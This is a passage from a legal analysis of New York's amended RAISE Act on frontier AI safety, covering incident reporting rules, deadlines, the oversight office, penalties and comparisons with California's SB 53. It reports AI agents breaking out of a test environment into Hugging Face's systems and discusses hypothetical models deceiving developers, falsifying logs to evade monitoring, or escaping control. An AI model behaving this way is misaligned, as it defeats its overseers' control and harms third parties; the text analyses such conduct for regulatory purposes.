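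OpenAI's defence relied partly on the ambiguity of its own document. If such a defence succeeds, other companies will have less reason to state their promises clearly.

New York's wording could make this defence harder to use. A company that describes in detail how it applies safeguards should state whether it takes one condition or two to trigger them. If the framework is unclear on that point, New York's attorney general could argue that the document itself fails to comply, without having to prove what the company originally meant.

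SB 53 required no further step if OpenAI's explanation only clarified what the framework already meant. But if the explanation materially changed the framework, the thirty-day rule on publishing changes applied, and a note in a safety report might not have been enough. The Amended Act has the same rule, so the same argument could arise in New York.

Neither state prescribes a test for long-range autonomy, and a company could describe an unreliable test in great detail, so more detail would not have settled whether the model had that capability. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it, and may change it as needed.

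### The lawsuits of November 2026

Two later cases in California rely on older laws. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups argue that the companies do not fully understand their systems and have no realistic plan to prevent the systems from causing harm.

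Much of the groups' evidence consists of the companies' own warnings. They cite a filing for Anthropic's planned share offering, in which the company said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. As in the thought experiment, the developers openly describe a grave danger and carry on. Such a public warning does not violate SB 53, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under that law, so the groups needed a different legal basis for their claim.

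On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That is close to alleging that OpenAI broke its framework, although internal policies can cover much more than a published framework does.

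The two claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to match the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. But the state also seeks court orders and the surrender of profits, while SB 53 provides only a fine when a company breaks its framework. A state that wants to change how a company tests its models may therefore find the older laws more useful.

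OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported on the case.

The lawsuit also shows why it matters who receives internal assessments. The California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of many incidents. SB 53 requires large developers to send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, but doesn't expressly allow that office to pass them on. New York's Office can give the summaries it receives to the attorney general without waiting for a subpoena,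 though these will cover only the assessments a developer has chosen to make.

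## Which incidents must be reported, and how fast

Frontier developers will usually have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Office. Few events will qualify, because most warning signs fall outside the definition until they lead to harm. The only exception is a model that deceives its developer.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), the codified text, lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

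| Event | What makes it reportable | Example that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury results | A thief copies the weights but hasn't used them |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | Harm results | A developer finds that its model could help make a biological weapon, but nobody has used it that way |
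| A frontier model gets out of control | It causes death or bodily injury | A runaway model deletes a company's files |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it | A model lies to its monitor during a test of whether it will lie |

A theft of model weights or a loss of control is reportable if it causes any bodily injury, even one broken wrist. Financial damage alone doesn't make either one reportable. If a model went out of control and destroyed $900 million worth of a bank's records without hurting anyone, it would not be a reportable loss of control.

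The Act doesn't define "loss of control". The term would presumably cover a model that keeps working after its developer tries to stop it, but probably not one that carries out a criminal's instructions, because a person is still directing it.

If a thief copies a model's weights in March and uses them in an attack that injures someone in September, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only in September. The developer may never learn that the attacker used its model.

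#### Deception of the developer

A model's deception can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. The model used deceptive techniques.
2. It used them against its developer. Deceiving a customer or another company isn't enough.
3. It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. It did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.
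5. The way it did so demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose an AI agent writing code for its developer falsifies its activity log to hide that it has been collecting passwords. This clearly meets the first four conditions. If the passwords open the systems that store the model's weights, it probably meets the fifth as well. An agent that falsely claims to have finished a task has deceived its developer, but it hasn't subverted any controls.

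The evaluation exception lets developers test for deception without reporting every instance they find. It covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so a model that unexpectedly tampered with its monitoring during a mathematics test could still cause a reportable incident. However, the tests designed to elicit deception produce the clearest evidence of it, and developers never have to put that evidence in an incident report. A large developer might have to include it in a transparency report or a quarterly summary, but those can come much later.

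The fifth condition is hard to apply because the Act does not define a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. A case of log tampering would raise a developer's risk estimate considerably if it had believed that its model never tampered with logs, but only a little if it had already concluded that the model sometimes does. A developer with a pessimistic assessment could therefore have fewer incidents to report than one that had been too optimistic.

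Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) wrongly includes the words about materially increased risk in the definition of catastrophic risk, as a limit on when a model's evasion of control counts. In the statute, those words apply only to deception.

### Does a catastrophe have to reach its full size?

The least clear part of the definition is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". It is uncertain whether a developer must report an event below the Act's threshold of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

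In the earlier example, a user kills forty people with a nerve agent made with expert-level help from a model. Nobody steals the model's weights, and the model doesn't escape control or deceive its developer, so the attack is reportable only if a catastrophic risk materialized.

The Act defines the risk by its outcome, which suggests that the risk materializes only when the full outcome occurs. The legislature could have set the threshold here at a single injury, as it did for stolen weights and loss of control.

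The argument for including smaller harms starts from the words "harm resulting from". Those words would be redundant if materialization meant the fifty deaths themselves. They make more sense if materialization is the release of the nerve agent and the harm is whatever follows. The number of victims may depend on the wind or on how quickly ambulances arrive, neither of which changes how dangerous the model was.

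The law's purpose also supports this reading. In its findings, the New York State Legislature calls timely reports essential for the authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Letting developers wait to report until there were more than 50 victims would not serve that aim.

The full-size reading fits the definition of catastrophic risk better, and a court might prefer it when deciding whether to fine a company under an unclear provision. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because serious injuries count towards the fifty, and an attack that kills forty people will often seriously injure more than ten others. A developer also doesn't need a final count, because it must report once it knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

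### The wider definition in the June 2025 bill

The June 2025 bill was clearer about large-scale harm but depended on it less. Its term was "safety incident", which included any known harm large enough to meet the bill's threshold for critical harm. The text published by the New York State Senate also covered four kinds of event that might cause no harm at all:

- a frontier model acting autonomously in a way that no user had requested
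- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorized use of a frontier model

Each event had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which excluded many trivial cases. For example, an employee's housemate who borrowed his account to plan a holiday would have been an unauthorized user, but this would not have been evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths.

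When the Senate passed the bill, Gounardes said companies would have to disclose incidents such as a malicious actor stealing a dangerous model or a model behaving dangerously. Under the Amended Act, companies must report a theft only if it leads to an injury, and dangerous behaviour only if it causes harm or involves deceiving the developer.

The June 2025 bill was narrower in that only large developers had to report, but it had no exception for evaluations. A large developer might have had to report a model that escaped control during a safety test, even if the test was meant to check for that.

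### When the 72 hours begin

The reporting period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has (New York State Senate, *Section 1422 Reporting*, 2026).

Suppose engineers at a developer learn at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its agents kept running after they tried to stop it. The agent disrupted a hospital's computers, and a patient was injured as a result. The company's safety committee meets at 3 p.m. on Friday 5 March and determines that this was a critical safety incident.

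| Trigger | When it happened | End of the 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 9 a.m., Monday 1 March | 9 a.m., Thursday 4 March |
| Determination by the committee | 3 p.m., Friday 5 March | 3 p.m., Monday 8 March |

The Act joins the two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which deadline applies if they differ. The earlier one almost certainly applies. Otherwise, developers could postpone a report by postponing a meeting, and the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect. The company in the example is therefore late before its committee meets.

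Many descriptions of the law leave out the reasonable-belief trigger. The governor's signing announcement, reproduced in *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, gives companies 72 hours from "determining that an incident occurred". *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, a note by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the deadline the same way and reports that it was among the most contentious points in the negotiations. A company relying on either account might think it could finish its investigation first. The National Law Review gives better advice, which is to check during the investigation whether the facts already support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

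The Act does not specify whose knowledge counts. An engineer may see the important facts days before a manager or lawyer does. A court would probably treat the knowledge of staff responsible for handling incidents as the company's own, but this is less clear for a junior employee in another department. The National Law Review recommends recording when relevant facts became known, who assessed them and when the company made its reporting decisions. It also suggests running a simulated incident to see whether staff recognize that it may need reporting and reach the people who can act on it.

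Neither trigger applies until the developer knows something about an incident, so a company with poor monitoring could go months without having to report. The Act addresses this only indirectly, by requiring large developers, but not smaller ones, to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow that description.

### Warnings of imminent danger

If a developer learns that a critical safety incident has put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within a shorter deadline of 24 hours. If the hospital's computers were still failing and other patients were in danger, the developer would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday 2 March, assuming it discovered the danger at the same time as the other facts.

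Developers must give this warning in addition to the report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), which cites the Office's own page. The statute's wording could suggest that the warning is enough, because it makes the 72-hour duty "subject to" the paragraph on imminent danger.

The most serious weakness of the 24-hour rule is that it applies only to an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model in an attack the next day. The theft has not yet injured anyone, so it isn't a critical safety incident and the Act doesn't require a warning, even though this is when a warning could do the most good. The developer would probably call the police anyway, and other laws might require it to.

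### What goes into a report

An incident report can be short. The Office's reporting system must ask for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model

The first three were also in the June 2025 bill. The question about internal use should help the state learn whether models are causing harm before release. The Act doesn't require the developer to identify the cause, estimate the damage or explain how it will prevent another incident. Three days may be too short to work these out, but the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to report them later either.

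A developer that learns more may file an amended report, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but the word "may" makes this optional. If a developer reports one injury and learns six days later that there were thirty, it apparently doesn't have to correct the number, although repeating the old figure could break the ban on false or misleading statements. The Office may consider requiring more information after an incident.

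Members of the public can also report a suspected incident, as WRFA noted in its coverage of the state's preparations. This could help when a developer doesn't know what its model has done or doesn't want to admit it. A hospital, for example, could report an attack on its computers, but it might not know which model was responsible or whether the developer was using that model internally.

### Models that someone else has modified

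The governor promised in the approval memorandum that developers would be able to state the limits of what they knew about models modified by outsiders, but the Amended Act omits that provision.

Berman and Oberfield thought the promised wording would let companies distinguish what they controlled from what others controlled. The closest provision in the Amended Act, in its section on penalties, preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. A developer could use that argument to dispute blame, but the provision doesn't excuse it from reporting.

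Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, a stranger removes its safeguards, and the altered model gets out of control and causes an injury. The Act covers any incident "pertaining to" one of the developer's frontier models. An altered copy could still be one of them, so it is safer to report. The developer can explain in its plain statement that it doesn't know what the stranger changed. The missing provision would have made this option explicit, but the developer can do this without it.

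### Reporting under a federal standard

A developer may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting standard instead of New York's. Davis Polk notes that the Office can approve federal laws or guidance as alternatives. The procedure has several steps:

1. The Office adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. Its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to New York's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
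2. A developer declares to the Office that it intends to follow the federal standard.
3. It then complies with New York's rules on incidents to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. It sends the Office a copy of each required incident report when it sends the report to the federal authorities.

The Office must revoke the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. The developer can also withdraw its declaration and return to New York's rules.

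A standard with a 30-day deadline would probably not qualify, because it would be much weaker than a 72-hour rule. The standard doesn't have to require reports to New York, since developers must send the state copies anyway.

The procedure could also make voluntary federal guidance binding. Once a developer has declared that it will follow a designated document, it violates the RAISE Act if it fails to meet the document's standards.

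SB 53 has a similar option, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If both states designated the same federal standard, a developer could follow one set of reporting rules instead of two. This would address part of the industry's objection to differing state laws, but only if the federal government adopted a standard strict enough for New York.

### California's fifteen days

SB 53 covers the same four kinds of critical safety incident, but it gives developers 15 days to report them to California's Office of Emergency Services. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, according to the statute's text on the legal website Counsel Stack, so a developer that discovers a January incident in June has 15 days from the discovery. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself, which would be much stricter.

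| | June 2025 bill | SB 53 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Large developers | All frontier developers | All frontier developers |
| Near misses | Covered if they show an increased risk of critical harm | Only deception of the developer | Only deception of the developer |
| What starts the period | Learning of the incident, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
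| Usual deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate rule | 24 hours | 24 hours |

SB 53 does not mention reasonable belief, so a developer in California could more easily argue that it discovered an incident only when it confirmed it. In the hospital example, California's deadline would be 16 March if the engineers discovered the incident on Monday, or 20 March if discovery required the committee's decision. New York's deadline would be 4 March in either case.

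New York's 72-hour rule should give officials more time than California's law does to respond while an incident is still developing. Mondaq calls the rule a marked departure from California's law, which is true of the timing. But the two laws define incidents the same way, so officials won't normally learn of incidents through New York's law that they wouldn't learn of through California's.

### Two incidents from 2026

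Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 are useful test cases, although the Amended Act was not yet in force. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems, and California later sued OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI and METR published reports on the break-in in August. The other incident, in June, was access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September.

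#### The Hugging Face breach

Under the Amended Act, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Most people would probably say that agents leaving a test environment and attacking another company is a loss of control, but a breach of a company's computers would not normally injure or kill anyone. Hugging Face hosts many models, but even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights there, the incident would still have counted only if someone had been harmed physically.

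The breach involved two of the kinds of conduct listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, because the agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. Under the reading that requires full-scale harm, it would also have had to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or more than fifty deaths or serious injuries. Under the wider reading, a smaller loss might be enough, but only if OpenAI's conduct had first created a foreseeable and material risk of harm on the full scale.

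That leaves deception. The evaluation exception probably wouldn't apply if OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, because it wouldn't have designed such a test to make them deceive OpenAI. But escaping from a test environment isn't necessarily deceptive. The escape would qualify only if the agents misled OpenAI to defeat its controls or monitoring, and did so in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

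The breach would therefore be reportable under the Amended Act if the agents deceived OpenAI in this way, and probably not otherwise. It would almost certainly have been reportable under the June 2025 bill, because the controls around the agents failed badly and an attack on a real company is good evidence that similar models could do greater harm. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it, starting when it learned enough to reasonably believe that its agents were responsible.

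SB 53 was already in force, but its definition raises the same doubts as the Amended Act's. If the breach qualified and OpenAI discovered it in July, its report to California was due by 15 August at the latest. A public report would not have replaced the one to the state.

#### The Medicare portal

Access to a portal wouldn't be a critical safety incident unless it caused harm of the required kind or involved deceiving OpenAI. Under the June 2025 bill, the answer would depend on whether a model acted without a request or a control failed critically, and on whether the incident showed an increased risk of critical harm. Improper access to health records can seriously breach privacy without being much evidence of that risk.

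The incident's location in Australia would not exclude it, because the Act requires the model, not the harm, to have a link to New York.

If the incident had qualified, OpenAI would have missed New York's deadline. Even if it learned enough to trigger the 72-hour limit as late as 31 August, the report would have been due on 3 September, a week before OpenAI reported the incident. It would have met California's deadline only if it discovered the incident on or after 26 August. In either state, it would also have had to send the report to the correct office.

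Neither law would have penalized the delay between June and August by itself, because the reporting period starts when the developer learns of the incident. If an incident goes unnoticed for weeks, better monitoring could matter more than a shorter deadline.

#### Whether California received a report

SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to a summary by the California Legislature, so the public cannot check with the state whether OpenAI or anyone else has reported an incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what consequences such reports will have.

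Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature, by 1 January 2027, its first annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The office must combine the information and remove names, so the report may not show whether it includes either of OpenAI's incidents. A report with no incidents would still be informative, because at least one major breach took place in 2026, the law's first year.

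### A theft that hurts nobody

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group copies the weights of a developer's most capable model in April 2027. The developer has found that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons without its safeguards. The developer has no evidence that the thieves have used the model yet.

The developer doesn't have to report the theft under either the Amended Act or SB 53, because the theft has caused no injury, no catastrophe has occurred, and the model hasn't deceived anyone. Under the June 2025 bill, the developer would have had 72 hours to report it, because the theft is strong evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

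If the group uses the model in an attack that injures someone in September, the April theft becomes reportable once the developer learns enough to connect the theft to the attack. By then, the state would have lost five months in which it could have warned hospitals or helped find the thieves. Computer crime or data security laws might apply in the meantime.

A large developer could close this gap for itself by promising in its framework to report every theft of model weights to the Office within 72 hours. The promise would bind the developer until it changed its framework, but a developer worried about fines has little reason to make such a promise.

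### How much should developers have to report?

The case for a narrow definition is partly practical. Officials who receive hundreds of minor reports may miss an important one, and developers need to know when they must report. It is usually easier to establish whether someone was injured than whether an event shows an increased risk of a hundred deaths. A narrow duty may also suit smaller developers, which the June 2025 bill did not cover.

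A wide definition can also discourage companies from looking for problems. A developer that monitors its models well will find more control failures, so it will have more reports to write and more chances to miss a deadline. Under the June 2025 bill, a first failure to report could have cost up to $10 million.

The burden would still be manageable for the largest companies. Suppose a developer's monitors flag 1,000 suspicious actions a month and each takes two hours to check. That is 2,000 hours a month, enough work for twelve or thirteen full-time employees. A company that wanted to know what its models were doing would need to do most of those checks anyway, and only a few would lead to a report.

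The narrow definition isn't especially clear either. Developers have to decide what counts as a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether harm must reach the full scale of a catastrophe before they have to report it.

The strongest argument for a wider definition is that serious accidents are rare and near misses are more common. Suppose that one control failure in a hundred injures someone, and that failures are independent. If only those with injuries are reportable, the chance that officials hear about none of twenty failures is

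0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If developers had to report only incidents that caused harm, regulators would probably receive no reports and might conclude that controls were working well. If developers also had to report near misses, regulators could look for a common cause before anyone was hurt.

This is also closer to the legislature's stated aim of monitoring dangerous capabilities as they emerge. When Hochul signed the bill, Bores said it would set the stage for greater "disclosure, learning, and legislative action". It would be better for a state to learn from the failures that precede an injury than from the injury itself.

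A wider duty could set different deadlines for different incidents. Developers could report injuries, dangerous thefts and deception within 72 hours, and send a confidential list of other serious control failures every three months. That would reduce the number of urgent reports while still informing the state of near misses. The Office could probably require this list under its power to add reporting requirements, without waiting for the legislature to change the definition.

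## The oversight office, penalties and limits on enforcement

A rule on near misses would have to come from the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which administers the Act. The Office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), the regulator of the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT can collect information, charge large developers for its costs and require further disclosure. It has no express power to make a company test a model or delay a release. For most breaches, only the attorney general can seek a fine.

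### Registration and fees

Under section 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file with the Office. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act gives the Office no express power to reject a complete statement. A company could therefore register even if its latest model had crossed every danger threshold in its framework.

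The statement covers the company rather than its models. The developer must give its business names, its main address, its New York offices, three contacts and some of its owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, and many public companies have no such owner. A 12% investor in a private laboratory would therefore drop out of its next statement if the laboratory went public. Federal securities law already requires large holders of public companies to identify themselves, which may explain the difference.

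A developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model is transferred or the reported information changes materially. The Office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contacts. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the freedom of information law but doesn't mention disclosure statements, so journalists could probably request the ownership details, subject to the law's general exceptions, such as those for trade secrets.

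Large developers also pay "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the law, but the Act doesn't specify what the shares are based on, so DFS will have to choose a method. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a Ukrainian news report, puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and staff. If the Office recovered that amount from five companies in equal shares, each would pay $2.08 million. If it divided the cost by revenue, and one company earned $40 billion and the other four $1 billion each, the largest would pay about $9.5 million and the others about $236,000 each.

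If a company doesn't register, files false information or fails to pay, the Office can impose penalties itself after notice and a hearing. It can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or uncorrected, plus any fees owed. A company that stayed unregistered for all of 2027 would owe $365,000 and its share of the costs. The attorney general could probably seek up to $1 million as well, because a disclosure statement is a document the Act requires developers to transmit. The Paypers reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work.

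### Receiving and sharing reports

The Office must review every incident report from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass reports on to "other governmental entities", considering how serious the incident was and whether the danger continues. The Act doesn't limit this to bodies in New York, so the Office could warn California or a federal agency.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. However, the reports' exemption from public-records requests applies only under New York's own records law. Another state might have to release a report it received unless its own law protected it, so the Office would need to check that state's law before sending anything sensitive.

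From 1 January 2028, the Office must also produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, other information it thinks relevant and any changes it recommends to the Act. The Act requires the Office to send the report to the governor, legislative leaders and the senior members of two committees, but does not require it to publish the report, although WRFA describes it as public. Anonymizing the incidents may be difficult, since few companies train frontier models and journalists may already have covered the worst cases.

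### How far new rules could go

Section 1429 lets the Office adopt rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The Act gives three examples: providing information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the Office.

The power to "consider" a requirement likely includes the power to impose it, though a developer might argue otherwise. The previous sentence authorizes the Office to make rules, and an agency doesn't need statutory authority just to consider a requirement.

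Section 1429 concerns information, so a rule that every developer must run forty attempts to break its filters would probably go beyond it. But the Office could perhaps require developers to publish how many attempts they made and how many succeeded. A company could comply without testing anything by reporting zero attempts, but customers and journalists would see that figure, which might push companies to test more.

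Section 1429 doesn't limit these additional requirements to large developers. The Office could ask a smaller laboratory to summarize its risk assessments, which would fill a gap in the Act. However, the laboratory would face no fine under the Act if it refused.

The Office does not seem to have proposed any rules by early December 2026. New York agencies normally have to accept public comments on a proposed rule for sixty days, so a rule proposed now would take effect after 1 January unless DFS used its emergency procedure. For now, the department is relying on guidance for details such as the deadlines for quarterly summaries.

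### What the Office cannot do

The Act gives the Office no express power to test a model, inspect a developer's computers, approve a framework or stop a release. Under the Act, the state "assesses" developers only in the sense of charging them fees. The New York Governor's Office used the same word in December 2025 when it announced that the new office would "assess large frontier developers", which sounds like an evaluation of their safety.

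Bank examiners can read loan files and question staff, so they don't have to accept a bank's own summary of its risks. The Act gives the Office no similar powers over AI developers. If a developer's summary seemed too optimistic, the Office could ask questions, pass the summary to the attorney general or write a rule requiring more detail next time.

### How the state is setting up the Office

The Act refers only to an unnamed "office". Governor Hochul proposed DIGIT in her State of the State address on 13 January 2026, two months before she signed the Amended Act. The National Law Review reported that she wanted it to coordinate online safety and technology policy across the state, including laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. If the Office follows that plan, frontier AI will be only part of its work. Tech:NYC (2026) welcomed DIGIT as a source of "clear, consistent" rules.

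On 21 September, Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, who became deputy director for the RAISE Act. Gilman is a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and was previously head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). DFS employees with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and the state planned to hire more people in the following months. Gilman's background suits an office that mainly receives documents and checks whether they are complete, but judging the quality of a biological test will take different expertise.

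#### The Binghamton centre

Some of that expertise may come from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY (2026) announced the centre in January, with $30 million from donors led by an alumnus, Tom Secunda, and $25 million from the state. Hochul launched it on 10 November, the day the state opened its registration portal. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) names the interim directors as Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, who oversees research at Columbia University.

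More than 80 researchers are to work with the centre, using computers from Empire AI, the state-backed consortium. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that they will examine, among other things, whether AI systems are secure, whether people can manipulate them, and whether they produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' frameworks.

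The RAISE Act gives the centre no role and no right of access. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers can still use a released chatbot like any other customer and check whether the filters work as the company claims. But they can't test a model before release, or find out what it can do without its safeguards, unless the developer cooperates.

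The Office might be able to share confidential reports with the centre, because a public university could count as a governmental entity. The legal basis for sharing would be stronger if the legislature explicitly allowed it, particularly as the centre's interim directors come from private universities.

### Plans to strengthen the Act

When Hochul introduced Gilman, she said the state might look into a "kill switch", a way to shut down an AI system quickly. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026) describes her as following California, whose governor had already made a similar proposal. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, had introduced a federal bill that would require covered developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems.

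A developer can usually switch off a model that runs on its own computers. New York would have to decide whether to make developers prove they can do this, and whether a state official could order a shutdown. A kill switch would be much less useful for a model whose weights the developer had published or a thief had copied, since other people could keep running it. Hochul has not published a detailed proposal.

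Legislators have proposed more specific changes. World Journal's *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, a Chinese-language report, describes two bills from Senator Gounardes that were in committee in September. One would require an independent third party to check each year whether companies follow their frameworks, and the other would have the state set minimum standards for those frameworks. Reporters asked Hochul whether she regretted the changes she had negotiated to the original bill. She didn't answer directly, but said the law could be stronger and that the state could act in the next session.

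PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a broader bill called RAISE Act 2.0. It would require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification of each filing. It would also cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, so a company that spends heavily but has little revenue would no longer avoid the full set of duties. Clark (2026) reported in *AI 'kill switches' and the TERMINATOR Act* that another bill, the TERMINATOR Act, would also build on the current law. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

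### Fines and lawsuits

Under section 1427, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer on four grounds:

- it failed to publish or transmit a document that meets the Act's requirements
- it made a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits
- it failed to report a critical safety incident
- it failed to comply with its own framework

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The June 2025 bill would have allowed up to $10 million and then $30 million. This table compares the maximums with the revenue of a company that only just counts as large and one that earns $20 billion a year.

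| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (Amended Act, first violation) | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| $3 million (Amended Act, later violation) | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| $10 million (June 2025 bill, first violation) | 2% | 0.05% |
| $30 million (June 2025 bill, later violation) | 6% | 0.15% |

The larger company earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. If releasing a model a week early raised that week's revenue by 5%, the company would gain about $19 million, more than six times the highest fine for skipping a promised test. Even the June 2025 bill's first-violation fine would have been smaller than that gain. For the richest developers, the threat of bad publicity, an investigation or a lawsuit under another law probably matters more than either set of fines.

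#### Counting violations

The total depends on how a court counts violations, which the Act doesn't explain. Suppose a developer skips the same promised test before four releases, and the attorney general sues over all of them at once. If the last three are subsequent violations, the maximum is

$1 million + 3 × $3 million = $10 million

The developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if it comes after a court has found an earlier one. If that argument succeeded, the developer would face at most $4 million. The wording fits the higher figure slightly better, since it refers to a first violation, not a first judgment.

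It is also unclear whether a breach that lasts a hundred days is one violation or a hundred. The Act sets a daily penalty for failing to register, but section 1427 doesn't set one, so a court would probably treat a missing framework as one violation. RAISE Act 2.0 would charge up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Thirty days of a repeat violation could then cost $90 million, or 18% of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold.

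#### Smaller developers

Section 1427 allows civil penalties only against large frontier developers. A laboratory with $400 million in revenue has to report a critical safety incident, but if it conceals one in which its model injured people, the attorney general can't seek a civil penalty under the Act. California's SB 53 has the same gap.

Other laws may fill part of this gap in enforcement. The attorney general can use section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law to ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality by a business, which could include a smaller developer that kept ignoring its duties. It might also help against a large developer, because the Amended Act provides only for fines, while the June 2025 bill also let the attorney general seek a court order. Section 1424 preserves remedies under existing law. But a court could only order a company to obey the Act, which doesn't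 forbid releasing a dangerous model.

#### Private lawsuits

The Act does not give individuals a right to sue over violations. Someone injured by a model could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might cite the developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence of carelessness.

### The attorney general's AI unit

On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. The unit will be part of her office's Economic Justice Division and provide technical help for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). It will also enforce laws on chatbots, data security and intimate images. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity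 From States* (2026) reports that James was still looking for lawyers to staff the unit in late November.

The unit can act without a referral from DIGIT, either by comparing a published framework with a system card or by following up on a tip from an employee. It will probably depend on both, since most breaches of a framework happen inside a company and DIGIT will see only what the company submits.

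### Protection for whistleblowers

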